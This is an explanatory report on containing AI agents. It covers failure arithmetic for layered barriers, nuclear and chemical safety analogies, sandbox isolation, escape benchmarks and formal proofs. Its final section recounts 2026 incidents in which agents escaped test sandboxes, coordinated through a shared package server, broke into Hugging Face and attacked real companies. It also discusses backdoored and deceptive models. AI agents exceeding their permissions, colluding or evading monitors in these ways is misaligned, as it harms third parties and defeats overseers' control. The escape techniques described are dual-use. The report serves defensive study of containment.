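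NASA relied on other measures. The crew would vacuum up the lunar dust, the cabin's air system would filter out particles during the 63-hour trip home, and the astronauts would put on isolation garments before leaving the capsule. Recovery crews opened the hatch at sea, and the astronauts then spent three weeks in quarantine. IFLScience's *After returning from the moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* quotes John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, as saying "we would have been toast" if lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean had been present.

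Sencer's word "useless" goes a little too far, because the laboratory might still have contained a germ that lived in people but died in seawater. But if that germ had made an astronaut dangerously ill, he would have left quarantine. Apollo Explorer notes that anyone with a life-threatening illness would have gone to an ordinary hospital, whatever the cause.

*The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* reports the historian Dagomar Degroot's conclusion that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". Officials argued about the gap for years, but closing it would have endangered the crew or delayed the launch. The package server in OpenAI's tests was a similar case, since the agents needed some path to outside software to do their work.

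### What a second and a third barrier add

Suppose a hazard has to get past three barriers, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Real barriers often share something, such as a supplier, a power supply or a maintenance crew. A common-cause failure is when several barriers fail at once for the same reason. The nuclear industry has led the study of such failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

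The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It splits each barrier's chance of failure, *Q*, into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that disables every barrier at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. All *n* barriers then fail if the shared cause strikes, which has probability β*Q*, or if each fails separately, which has probability [(1 − β)*Q*]^*n*. When these probabilities are small, adding them gives a good approximation:

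*P* ≈ β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]^*n*.

With three barriers, *Q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and the separate part is 0.09³, or 0.000729. The total is 0.0107, about 1 in 93. Joint failure is almost eleven times as likely when a tenth of failures share a cause as when none do.

The table gives the chance that every barrier fails, when each one fails 10% of the time.

| Barriers in sequence | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
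|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last column, going from three barriers to ten barely lowers the result, because it can't fall below β*Q*. A developer with three barriers would gain more by halving each one's failure rate, which gives about 1 in 196, and still more by cutting the shared portion from 10% to 1%.

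The model is crude because it counts only the failure of a single item or of the whole group, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, part of the manual for a reliability program. A flaw that defeats an agent's container and the program supervising it, but leaves the traffic filter working, fits neither case. More detailed models assign a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures, but they require estimating more quantities from the same scarce data.

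Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that the hazard must pass every barrier in succession without failing. If each attempt on a barrier succeeds one time in ten, an agent that returns to the start after every failure needs 1,110 attempts on average to pass three barriers, while one that keeps its position after each success needs only 30. Much of the value of multiple barriers against an agent that searches for gaps therefore depends on taking away what it has gained, for instance by wiping its machine after short runs and replacing any passwords it could have read.

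### Five levels, and a flood

The nuclear industry has the most developed rules for depth. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels:

1. Careful design, construction and operation prevent faults.
2. Control and protection systems detect faults and correct them.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, keep an accident within the limits the plant was designed for.
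4. If the accident goes beyond those limits, operators try to stop it getting worse and to keep the radioactive material in.
5. Emergency services outside the plant protect the public from whatever gets out.

Physical containment is only part of this scheme. Most of the effort goes into keeping the barriers from coming under strain, and the fifth and last level is for when they have failed. For AI, the equivalent of that level would be the preparations that likely victims make, which a developer doesn't control, just as a plant operator doesn't fully control off-site emergency plans.

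The IAEA calls independence between levels key, because a failure at one level must not spread to the next. It also says that having several elements of defence doesn't justify running a plant with one of them missing. AI developers could adopt this rule without any mathematics, and one that did would stop its agents when monitoring went down, even if the sandbox was working.

The 1996 report also warned about fires, floods and earthquakes, because these can cause an accident and at the same time disable the equipment for dealing with it. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The backup diesel generators started, but the tsunami that followed flooded most of them, along with the switchgear and batteries. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Having several generators protected the plant if one broke down, but not if a flood reached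 nearly all of them.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, conclude that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They work for the French power company EDF, which operates reactors and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable as a judgement of the theory, which already required protection against floods. The practice was less reassuring, because fifteen years after the warning, a single flood could still disable safety systems at the plant together.

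The current guidance is a bit less demanding about independence. IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) calls for the levels to be independent "to the extent reasonably practicable", particularly the third and fourth. It also gives operators diagrams, called objective trees, for checking coverage. For each level, the operator starts from the functions that must keep working, such as removing heat from the fuel. The tree then lists what could threaten each function, the mechanisms that could cause each threat, and the measures against each mechanism, so a mechanism with no measure listed is a gap.

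An AI developer could draw such a tree for its sandbox, with "the agent has no route to the internet" as one of the functions. The tree would show which known mechanisms had no measures against them, but not mechanisms that nobody had thought of. The IAEA acknowledges that the first level can fail because of such mechanisms.

Some failures allow no independent backup. A reactor's pressure vessel is the standard example, because if it burst, the later levels of protection might not contain the damage. Designers respond with better materials, regular inspections and extra safety margins. In an AI test environment, the package server would warrant the same treatment, because it is the only barrier on its path. The IAEA sets a higher standard, called practical elimination, for the worst outcomes, which are large or early releases of radioactivity. The operator must show that the sequence of events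 leading to such a release is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

### Slices of cheese

In medicine and aviation, people usually picture depth with the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. Each barrier is a slice, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the idea to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason put in the holes. (The cheese was a later suggestion from Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigations.)

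The model helped shift attention from the last person who made a mistake to the conditions behind the mistake, which Reason called latent conditions. These include poor training and neglected maintenance, and an organisation can look for them before anything goes wrong.

Critics think the picture misleads people about how accidents happen. The engineer Nancy Leveson objected that it assumes the barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance. Sidney Dekker argued that it encourages safety staff to check the parts one by one and miss the behaviour of the whole system. Reason replied that he never meant it as a scientific model that an experiment could refute.

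Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason, pointing out that his critics attacked the simplified drawing he published for doctors in 2000 and ignored his earlier ones. A version from 1993 has a separate arrow for management decisions that weaken the barriers directly. That arrow can represent a common cause, such as a budget cut that may leave holes in every barrier. But most people know only the later drawing, and Leveson's criticism holds for the model as they know it. The criticism matters even more for AI containment, because an agent that searches for holes doesn't have to wait for them to line up by chance.

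The drawing doesn't even reliably convey the value of having multiple barriers. In a survey of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model, most agreed that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier.

### Tests for counting a barrier

Chemical engineers use a stricter procedure called layers of protection analysis. They take one cause and one consequence at a time and ask whether the safeguards between them are good enough, according to *Spotlight on Safety* from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). AIChE's *Overview of conditional modifiers* explains that they combine the cause's frequency, each layer's probability of failure and the outcome's severity, using deliberately cautious estimates.

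Suppose the device that controls the level in a chemical tank fails once in ten years. An alarm that prompts an operator to act fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The tank should then overflow once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm reads the same sensor as the failed controller, it will probably stay silent too. Engineers therefore leave the alarm out of the calculation, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years.

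A safeguard counts only if it prevents the harm when it works as designed and somebody can check it. It also must not depend on whatever started the accident, or share components with another layer that the engineers have already counted. Primatech, a safety consultancy, warns that mistakes in applying these criteria are common, and that a safeguard may qualify against one hazard and not another.

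The container, the virtual machine and the traffic filter would not have counted as barriers on the path through OpenAI's package server. A monitor watching the server's own connection to the internet could have counted, but only if it ran on a separate machine, because an agent that took over the server could switch off a monitor installed there. The developer would also have had to test the monitor by sending forbidden traffic and seeing whether anyone responded.

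The tests pose a problem when the accident starts with the AI itself. If the cause is a model that has learned to deceive its developers, a safeguard that relies on the model's honesty is not independent of that cause. A second copy of the same model, set to watch the first, may well fail too.

### Whether AI safeguards fail together

In October 2025, the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai wrote in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that they knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. Their paper starts from the same arithmetic. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

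One paper checks seven ways of aligning a model against seven conditions that might make them fail, including a sudden jump in capability, an early tendency to pretend to share the developers' goals, and collusion between AI systems. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses, and five of the seven conditions threaten all three. These techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which strengthens the answers that people rate highly; a version in which another AI gives the ratings; and the use of a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

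More varied combinations of techniques look better. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering reads and changes a model's internal activity, so it doesn't need a human to judge difficult answers. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, though both could fail if a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations, a problem that six of the seven techniques have. Nobody has shown that debate works well in the most capable models, so this combination is still a research proposal rather than a usable defence.

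Dung and Mai compare the techniques by argument and don't measure failure rates. They identify conditions that might defeat two techniques at once, but not how often those conditions will occur or how likely either technique is to fail under them, so the results don't give a value for β. They also set monitoring aside and don't assess sandboxes or access controls. They do think safeguards of a different type from alignment training would be valuable, because such safeguards should fail under different conditions.

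Some experiments they cite give more direct evidence. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a model with a hidden trigger that made it misbehave, and three standard kinds of safety training together could fail to remove it. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that had already had alignment training and trained them further on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in a wide range of unrelated situations. In terms of the beta-factor model, one cause had weakened many protections at once.

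In containment, shared causes of failure are often easier to see in the design. For example, a sandbox and its supervisor usually share host software. A developer can find many such dependencies from a diagram of its system before any agent finds them.

### How far the engineering models carry over

The tests for independence and the rule against running with an element missing carry over to AI fairly well, because both can be applied without knowing a failure rate. The calculations carry over less well. Reactor operators can estimate β from long records of failed pumps and valves, but an AI developer has only a short record for its sandboxes, and every new model may change the failure rates.

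An agent's ability can make several barriers fail together, even when the barriers share no parts. Suppose a weak agent gets past each of three software barriers 1% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time, and the next model has a one in ten chance of being strong. On average, each barrier then fails 5.9% of the time. Multiplying the three failure rates together gives a joint failure rate of about 1 in 4,900, but the true figure is about 1 in 80, because a strong model weakens all three barriers at once. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in so much widely used software that a leap of this kind isn't far-fetched.

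Barriers whose strength doesn't depend on the agent's skill at finding software flaws therefore add more protection than one would expect from their individual failure rates. One example is a machine with no physical connection to the internet. Another is a rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights, though a persuasive system might convince both of them.

Nuclear security may be a better model here than nuclear safety, because it deals with intruders who plan. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the fences, walls and sensors around a nuclear site aren't independent layers in the safety engineer's sense. They all serve to detect or delay an intruder, which is pointless unless guards respond. The same holds for an AI agent that searches for gaps, so a developer needs to know how long its barriers would delay an escape and whether its staff could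 notice and stop the agent within that time.

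## How sandboxes, isolation and access controls are tested for gaps

A developer can look for gaps in a barrier by studying its design and track record, by attacking it, or by proving that certain actions cannot get through. Each method misses some kinds of gap. The developer has more to check when the agent's environment shares more with the machine it runs on, because anything the two share is a possible path out.

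### What each kind of isolation shares with its host

The weakest kind of sandbox is a set of limits on an ordinary program. The operating system can block the program from certain files, cap the number of processes it starts, or refuse some of its system calls, which are requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system) for things like opening a file. The program still shares a kernel, and often files, with everything else on the machine. Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, has an option that runs an agent's commands in the same file system as the test itself. According to AISI's *Sandboxes*, testers should use this option only if the whole test already runs inside another sandbox.

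A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may offer a way out of every container on the machine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that a container alone is generally not a strong boundary. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* cites the Centre's advice to run the container inside a virtual machine as a bare minimum.

Google's gVisor places an imitation kernel between the container and the real kernel. This kernel handles most system calls itself and passes only a few to the real one. The imitation is incomplete, so some programs that work in a plain container fail under gVisor.

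A virtual machine runs its own kernel. It and its host share the hardware and the hypervisor, the program that imitates a computer for the virtual machine. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel is still confined to the virtual machine unless the hypervisor also has a flaw. This isolation slows the system somewhat and uses extra memory.

The strongest kind of isolation is a physically separate network. An agent there can reach the outside only through people, the storage devices they carry, or an unusual covert channel. It also loses access to live web pages, software packages and remote services, unless staff copy them in by hand.

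| Isolation | Shared with the host or the outside | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Kernel, often files and network | Only what the rules forbid |
| Container | Kernel | Direct use of the host's files and devices |
| Container with an imitation kernel | A small part of the kernel | Programs that need missing features |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | Some speed and memory |
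| Physically separate network | People and what they carry | Live access to anything outside |

This ranking mostly concerns isolation from the host. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three questions: which tools the model can use, whether it can break into the host, and what it can reach over the network. An agent in a virtual machine with an open internet connection is well isolated from its host but can still reach other systems over the internet.

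Tight isolation can also make a test less useful. AISI built its toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran Python code safely but gave the agent no internet or file system, so testers couldn't use them for long, realistic tasks. It is also hard to predict which tools an agent will need. The toolkit therefore offers containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in through a channel that an agent inside might attack. AISI was already considering this risk when it released the toolkit.

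### Five sandbox products compared

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that developers can use to run AI-written code. Each product relies on an engine, the software that isolates the code. The researchers ran all five products with default settings on one Linux server and probed them from the inside. They also read the engines' source code and the public records of flaws.

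| Product (engine) | Type | Risky kernel features within reach, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 | Flaws published in two years (escape type) | Engine in the default installation | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Imitation kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current | Continuous |
| e2b (Firecracker) | Virtual machine | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days | None |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | Virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current | None |
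| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Virtual machine | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days | Tests written but not run |
| daytona (runc) | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current | Two narrow tests |

The first count covers kernel features that past attacks have exploited and that code in the sandbox could still reach. Code in a virtual machine mostly reaches the virtual machine's own kernel, so eleven reachable features are more worrying for daytona, whose containers use the host's kernel, than for microsandbox, which uses virtual machines.

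Exposing fewer features gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws, but the remaining code may still have some. Firecracker permits 55 system calls, the shortest list that Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured. Yet both of the Firecracker flaws published in the two years to May 2026 could let an attacker affect the host, although nobody had demonstrated a complete takeover.

The five engines had a total of 11 published flaws in that period, and the Linux kernel had about 3,500. Ordinary programs can't trigger all of the kernel flaws, but any they can trigger endangers a container's host. In a virtual machine, the same flaw usually gives an attacker control of only the virtual machine's own kernel. This difference is a better argument for virtual machines than the engines' own records, which contain too few flaws to compare.

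The biggest practical differences were in patching. Fixes for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc were almost always available on the day a flaw was announced, and gVisor's recent fixes had shipped between 165 and 458 days before the announcement. But the products didn't always include these fixes. By default, arrakis used a February 2025 version of Cloud Hypervisor that lacked the fixes for two serious flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b had a similar problem, while daytona, which has the weakest type of isolation, was up to date. A developer who chooses a virtual machine for its stronger isolation but never updates it may lose much of the benefit.

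Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, can find flaws before an attacker does if the tests are run. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing tests, but their public system checked only that the tests compiled. One of the 18 covered the component where an outside security researcher later found a serious flaw by hand.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov refused to rank libkrun's security record because it had no published flaws, public fuzzing or academic studies, and the lack of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked. Similarly, an engine with more published flaws may simply have had more people searching for them.

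Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't try to break out of any sandboxes. They also left out leaks through processor timing and attacks on the systems that manage sandboxes, and they couldn't see private fuzzing by companies such as Amazon and Google. A developer can use their method to learn that an engine is 15 months out of date, but not how many unknown flaws the newest version has or how likely the next model is to find one.

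### Letting models try to escape

A more direct test is to put a model in a sandbox and tell it to get out. SandboxEscapeBench, the test in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, has 18 tasks of this kind. In each one, researchers from Oxford and AISI gave the container, or the software around it, a known weakness. They put a short secret text in a file outside the container, on the virtual machine that runs it. The model is told that it is in a container and has to escape, but not which weakness is there. It passes if it submits the text.

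Security experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. The two easiest levels take less than half an hour, and the hardest takes one to two hours, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* Each model made five attempts at each task.

In the first round, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well at the easiest levels, which consist of common configuration mistakes. They succeeded 40% of the time at level 3 and never solved a task at level 4 or 5. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

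GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it was newer than GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget, and in almost half of its attempts it produced language resembling a refusal. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. The researchers suspect that changes in training made GPT-5.2 worse as an agent, but they can't check this from outside the company. A low score may partly reflect a model stopping early, and a developer can't assume the model would do so in other circumstances.

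Within two months of publishing these results, the researchers had tested several newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once. Comparing this with Opus 4.5's 49% overstates the improvement, because a task now counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 attempts, a success rate of about 84%. It could also use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, 40 times as many as the first group. Even so, a test that no model had come close to completing had become too easy to show whether another model was stronger than Mythos Preview. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks, which may stay useful for longer.

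In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's own attacks. They count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act, though counting it this way is fair only if someone is monitoring the sandbox.

In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. A tester who uses a small token budget may conclude that a sandbox is secure when an agent with more tokens or retries would escape. Developers should test with at least as many tokens and retries as the agent will have when deployed.

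During development, models found four ways out that the researchers hadn't intended and had to close. This accidental finding may be the most useful one for containment. The researchers were experts building a sandbox specifically to hold escaping agents, and they still left gaps. An escape test can therefore find real mistakes in a particular set-up, which a developer can fix before using the set-up for anything dangerous.

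The success rates don't measure the chance that a model would escape from a well-run sandbox. The researchers planted the weaknesses, all of which were already public, so a carefully configured and fully patched container should have none of them. Nobody monitored the agents, so they had no need to hide. The test also leaves out hypervisor escapes, hardware leaks and attempts to persuade staff. Because it contains no zero-days, it can't measure how well a model finds unknown vulnerabilities, the skill that matters most once a developer has fixed the known ones. Project Glasswing had already shown that Mythos Preview can find them in other software.

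*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes RedCode, which measures whether agents will write or run code already known to be risky, not whether a barrier would contain it. Its makers ran more than 4,000 cases on 19 models and found that agents refused dangerous operating-system commands more readily than code with subtle bugs. SandboxEval examines the test software, checking whether untrusted code can leak data, change files or reach the network. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* uses the same container at medium and hard difficulty and changes only the hints in the prompt. A lower score in hard mode would therefore show how much a model depends on hints, not that the barrier is stronger.

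### A proof that covers every request

Every escape test leaves open what a better model would do. Moon and Varshney avoid that problem with a mathematical proof that assumes nothing about the model's abilities or intentions. The proof is about the framework, the ordinary software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. It has five steps:

1. List every kind of action the model can request. Treat the model as a box that may return any action on the list at any moment, for any reason.
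2. Write a policy that specifies which effects the software may produce, given the state of the system and the requested action.
3. Describe a simple abstract machine and prove that it always obeys the policy. Then describe a more detailed machine that works as the real software does.
4. Prove that the two machines start in matching states, and that for every step the detailed machine can take, the simple one has a matching step with the same request and a corresponding effect.
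5. Prove that whenever the simple machine's step obeys the policy, the detailed machine's matching step does too.

The result follows by induction. The machines match at the start, and if they match after any number of steps, they also match after the next one. So no series of requests, however long, can make the detailed machine produce a forbidden effect.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Its interface allowed four kinds of action. The policy let the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified them. Checking each path through the program took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

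Unlike an escape rate, this result doesn't get weaker when a stronger model arrives. But it depends on an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the listed actions. Suppose a permitted request triggers a flaw in the operating system that opens a network connection. The machines in the proof have no operating system and no such connection, so the proof doesn't cover this event, and the agent could escape even though the proof is correct.

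A proof about an agent framework does not cover flaws in the programming language, the sandbox or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. In OpenAI's tests, a proof about the agents' framework would not have covered the flaw in the package server either.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the list of permitted actions is. If the list includes "run any command", as it usually does for coding agents, the proof shows only that the agent ran commands. The method therefore suits an agent with a few well-defined jobs, such as reading certain files and filling in a form, much better than one that a developer is testing for hacking skill. Moon and Varshney haven't yet tried it on a framework with dozens of actions.

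The policy itself may also be wrong or empty. In one experiment, the AI models writing a specification had access to the program's code and detected that the standard template didn't fit it. They left one of the template's fields blank, so the safety rule for that field was true only because it applied to nothing. The proof passed Dafny's verification and three extra checks that Moon and Varshney had added to catch poor specifications. A person still has to read the policy and judge whether it forbids the right things.

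Moon and Varshney recommend using a verified framework together with a sandbox. The proof can rule out forbidden requests, and the sandbox limits the damage from flaws beneath the framework.

### How far the evidence supports a claim

A developer with a patched engine, some failed escape attempts and a proof about its framework still has to decide what this evidence shows overall. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for this, based on fifteen dimensions of evidence about a test environment. These include containment, how much the logs capture, whether someone else can repeat the test, how realistic the network is, and whether the testers tried credible attacks. Reviewers grade each dimension as absent, weak, moderate or strong, always in relation to a particular claim.

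The claim then gets the lowest grade of any dimension it depends on. In symbols, if *D* is the claim, Rel(*D*) the set of dimensions it needs, and *e*(*d*) the grade of dimension *d*, the support for the claim is at most

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over all *d* in Rel(*D*).

Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that performs well on test websites and tools. Suppose the logs are complete and anyone can repeat the runs, so the grades for both are strong. Someone then claims that the agent would be safe with real accounts. Nobody has tested whether the permission checks would hold with real accounts, so there is no containment grade and the claim is unsupported. Running thousands more tasks on the test websites wouldn't change that. The evidence does support the smaller claim that the agent completed those tasks with the permissions it had.

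A developer may have strong evidence that a sandbox contained its current model. Whether the sandbox will contain the next model also depends on whether results from one model carry over to a stronger one, and for unknown software flaws the evidence of that is weak. When the rule is applied to this question of timing, the claim that the sandbox will contain the next model is also weak, however many times the current model fails to escape.

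Containment gets a strong grade only if someone has tested both the boundary and the means of stopping the system. Singh and colleagues also want records showing that each control was switched on during the run in question. For a robot's emergency stop, the records would show what triggered the stop, how long it took and where the robot ended up.

The threat model has ten classes, ranging from a model that misuses its tools to a supplier that ships a poisoned component. Some of these threats cause harm outside the sandbox. Others make the evidence unreliable, as when a model hides unsafe behaviour during a test, an insider leaves failed runs out of a report, or a manager treats a narrow experiment as proof that a product is safe. Dishonest staff can also compromise a leak test on a reactor, but the reactor building does not behave differently because it is being tested.

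Singh and colleagues reviewed 169 sources and ran no new experiments. They used their own judgement to assign the grades and to choose which dimensions a claim needs. They forbid dropping a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient, but a company grading itself could still do so. The rule is better at identifying missing evidence than at showing that the evidence is complete. The result is not a probability, and strong grades throughout don't prove that a system is safe.

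### Users, permissions and thieves

Sandbox tests don't show whether the right people are using a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says the usual access controls are identity checks on users, different levels of access, staged release, and limits on what the model itself can reach. Companies test these controls with their own staff, outside red teams, bug bounties, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends.

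The Forum describes testing controls separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find which control is weak, and combined tests can expose failures among controls that each work properly. For example, an identity check and a usage limit might each pass its own test, but a group of approved users could still pool their accounts to get around the limit. The Forum's report describes its members' practices and gives no failure rates, so it can help a developer plan tests but not judge whether any company's controls are good enough.

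Testers of access controls also need to choose an attacker to imitate. For the theft of model weights, the best-known scale is the set of five security levels published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
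| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Google DeepMind uses this scale in its framework, which in 2026 called for level 2 or above for three types of dangerous capability. Anthropic uses its own scale, and its third level of protection, introduced in May 2025, did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. The companies set these targets for themselves, and having a target doesn't show that an attacker at that level would fail.

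RAND's researchers judged level 5 out of reach in 2024. They expected it to take years of work, probably with help from national security agencies. A developer that waits for a threshold test to show the need for level 5 will therefore probably start too late. If level 5 took three years to build and the developer tested its models every three months, preparation would have to begin while models were still at least three and a quarter years of progress away from needing that protection. Otherwise the developer would have to stop and wait.

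## What the sandbox escapes of 2026 show about gaps and response times

In 2026, AI agents escaped from real test environments at several organisations through gaps that nobody had planted. The records of these escapes show how long people took to notice and what they did next, which laboratory tests of a sandbox leave out. Those times matter a great deal to a developer who plans to improve containment through use.

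### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The first signs came two months before the breach. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. The gap was that separate runs could all read and write in one shared place, and it involved no software flaw.

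By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, this time by exploiting a flaw in its software. At about the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access, but OpenAI lists no action that followed.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks, used another unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. They advised that the test could continue, and may well have thought signs of hacking were normal in a hacking test.

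The agents' activity went on for another week, until it overloaded the server late on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and took the server offline on 5 July. They built a replacement, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the functions that agents had exploited. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much agents in separate runs had been working together, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

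OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew about in the server's software, but the software contained others. The repaired server went online early on 6 July, and slightly less than two days later, at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached an outside website through it. That afternoon, agents started a new message board using an ordinary feature that the repair had left available. On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet. The traffic filter blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server instead.

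The model behind most of this activity was in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that the model's attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more frequent over part of that training, and that some of them earned rewards. Leaving a gap open during training can therefore teach a model to look for gaps. The choice of test made things worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

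Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them. Early on 11 July the agents obtained internal credentials through a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, and by that afternoon they were running commands on its production servers. The last kind of gap was excessive permissions, which let the agents reach many other systems from one compromised server. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

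People would have struggled to keep up with the pace of the attack. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, were involved between 7 and 13 July.

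Hugging Face noticed the compromise before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security signals, flagged the compromise. The company went public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and was about a later group of agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them had escaped from a container through a publicly known kernel flaw that had not been patched. In a separate run, agents running on a different model (a relative of Astra, which OpenAI later classed as Critical in hacking) regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage. Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July and had blocked all new ones by 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging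 Face realized they were investigating the same incident.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, across three incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All six took place in, or in contact with, an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for developers. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

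Both companies were counting on a barrier that was missing. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

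The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's first review also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators at METR, the company found another set of runs with internet access, including a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. This raised Anthropic's count to seven runs in four incidents, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

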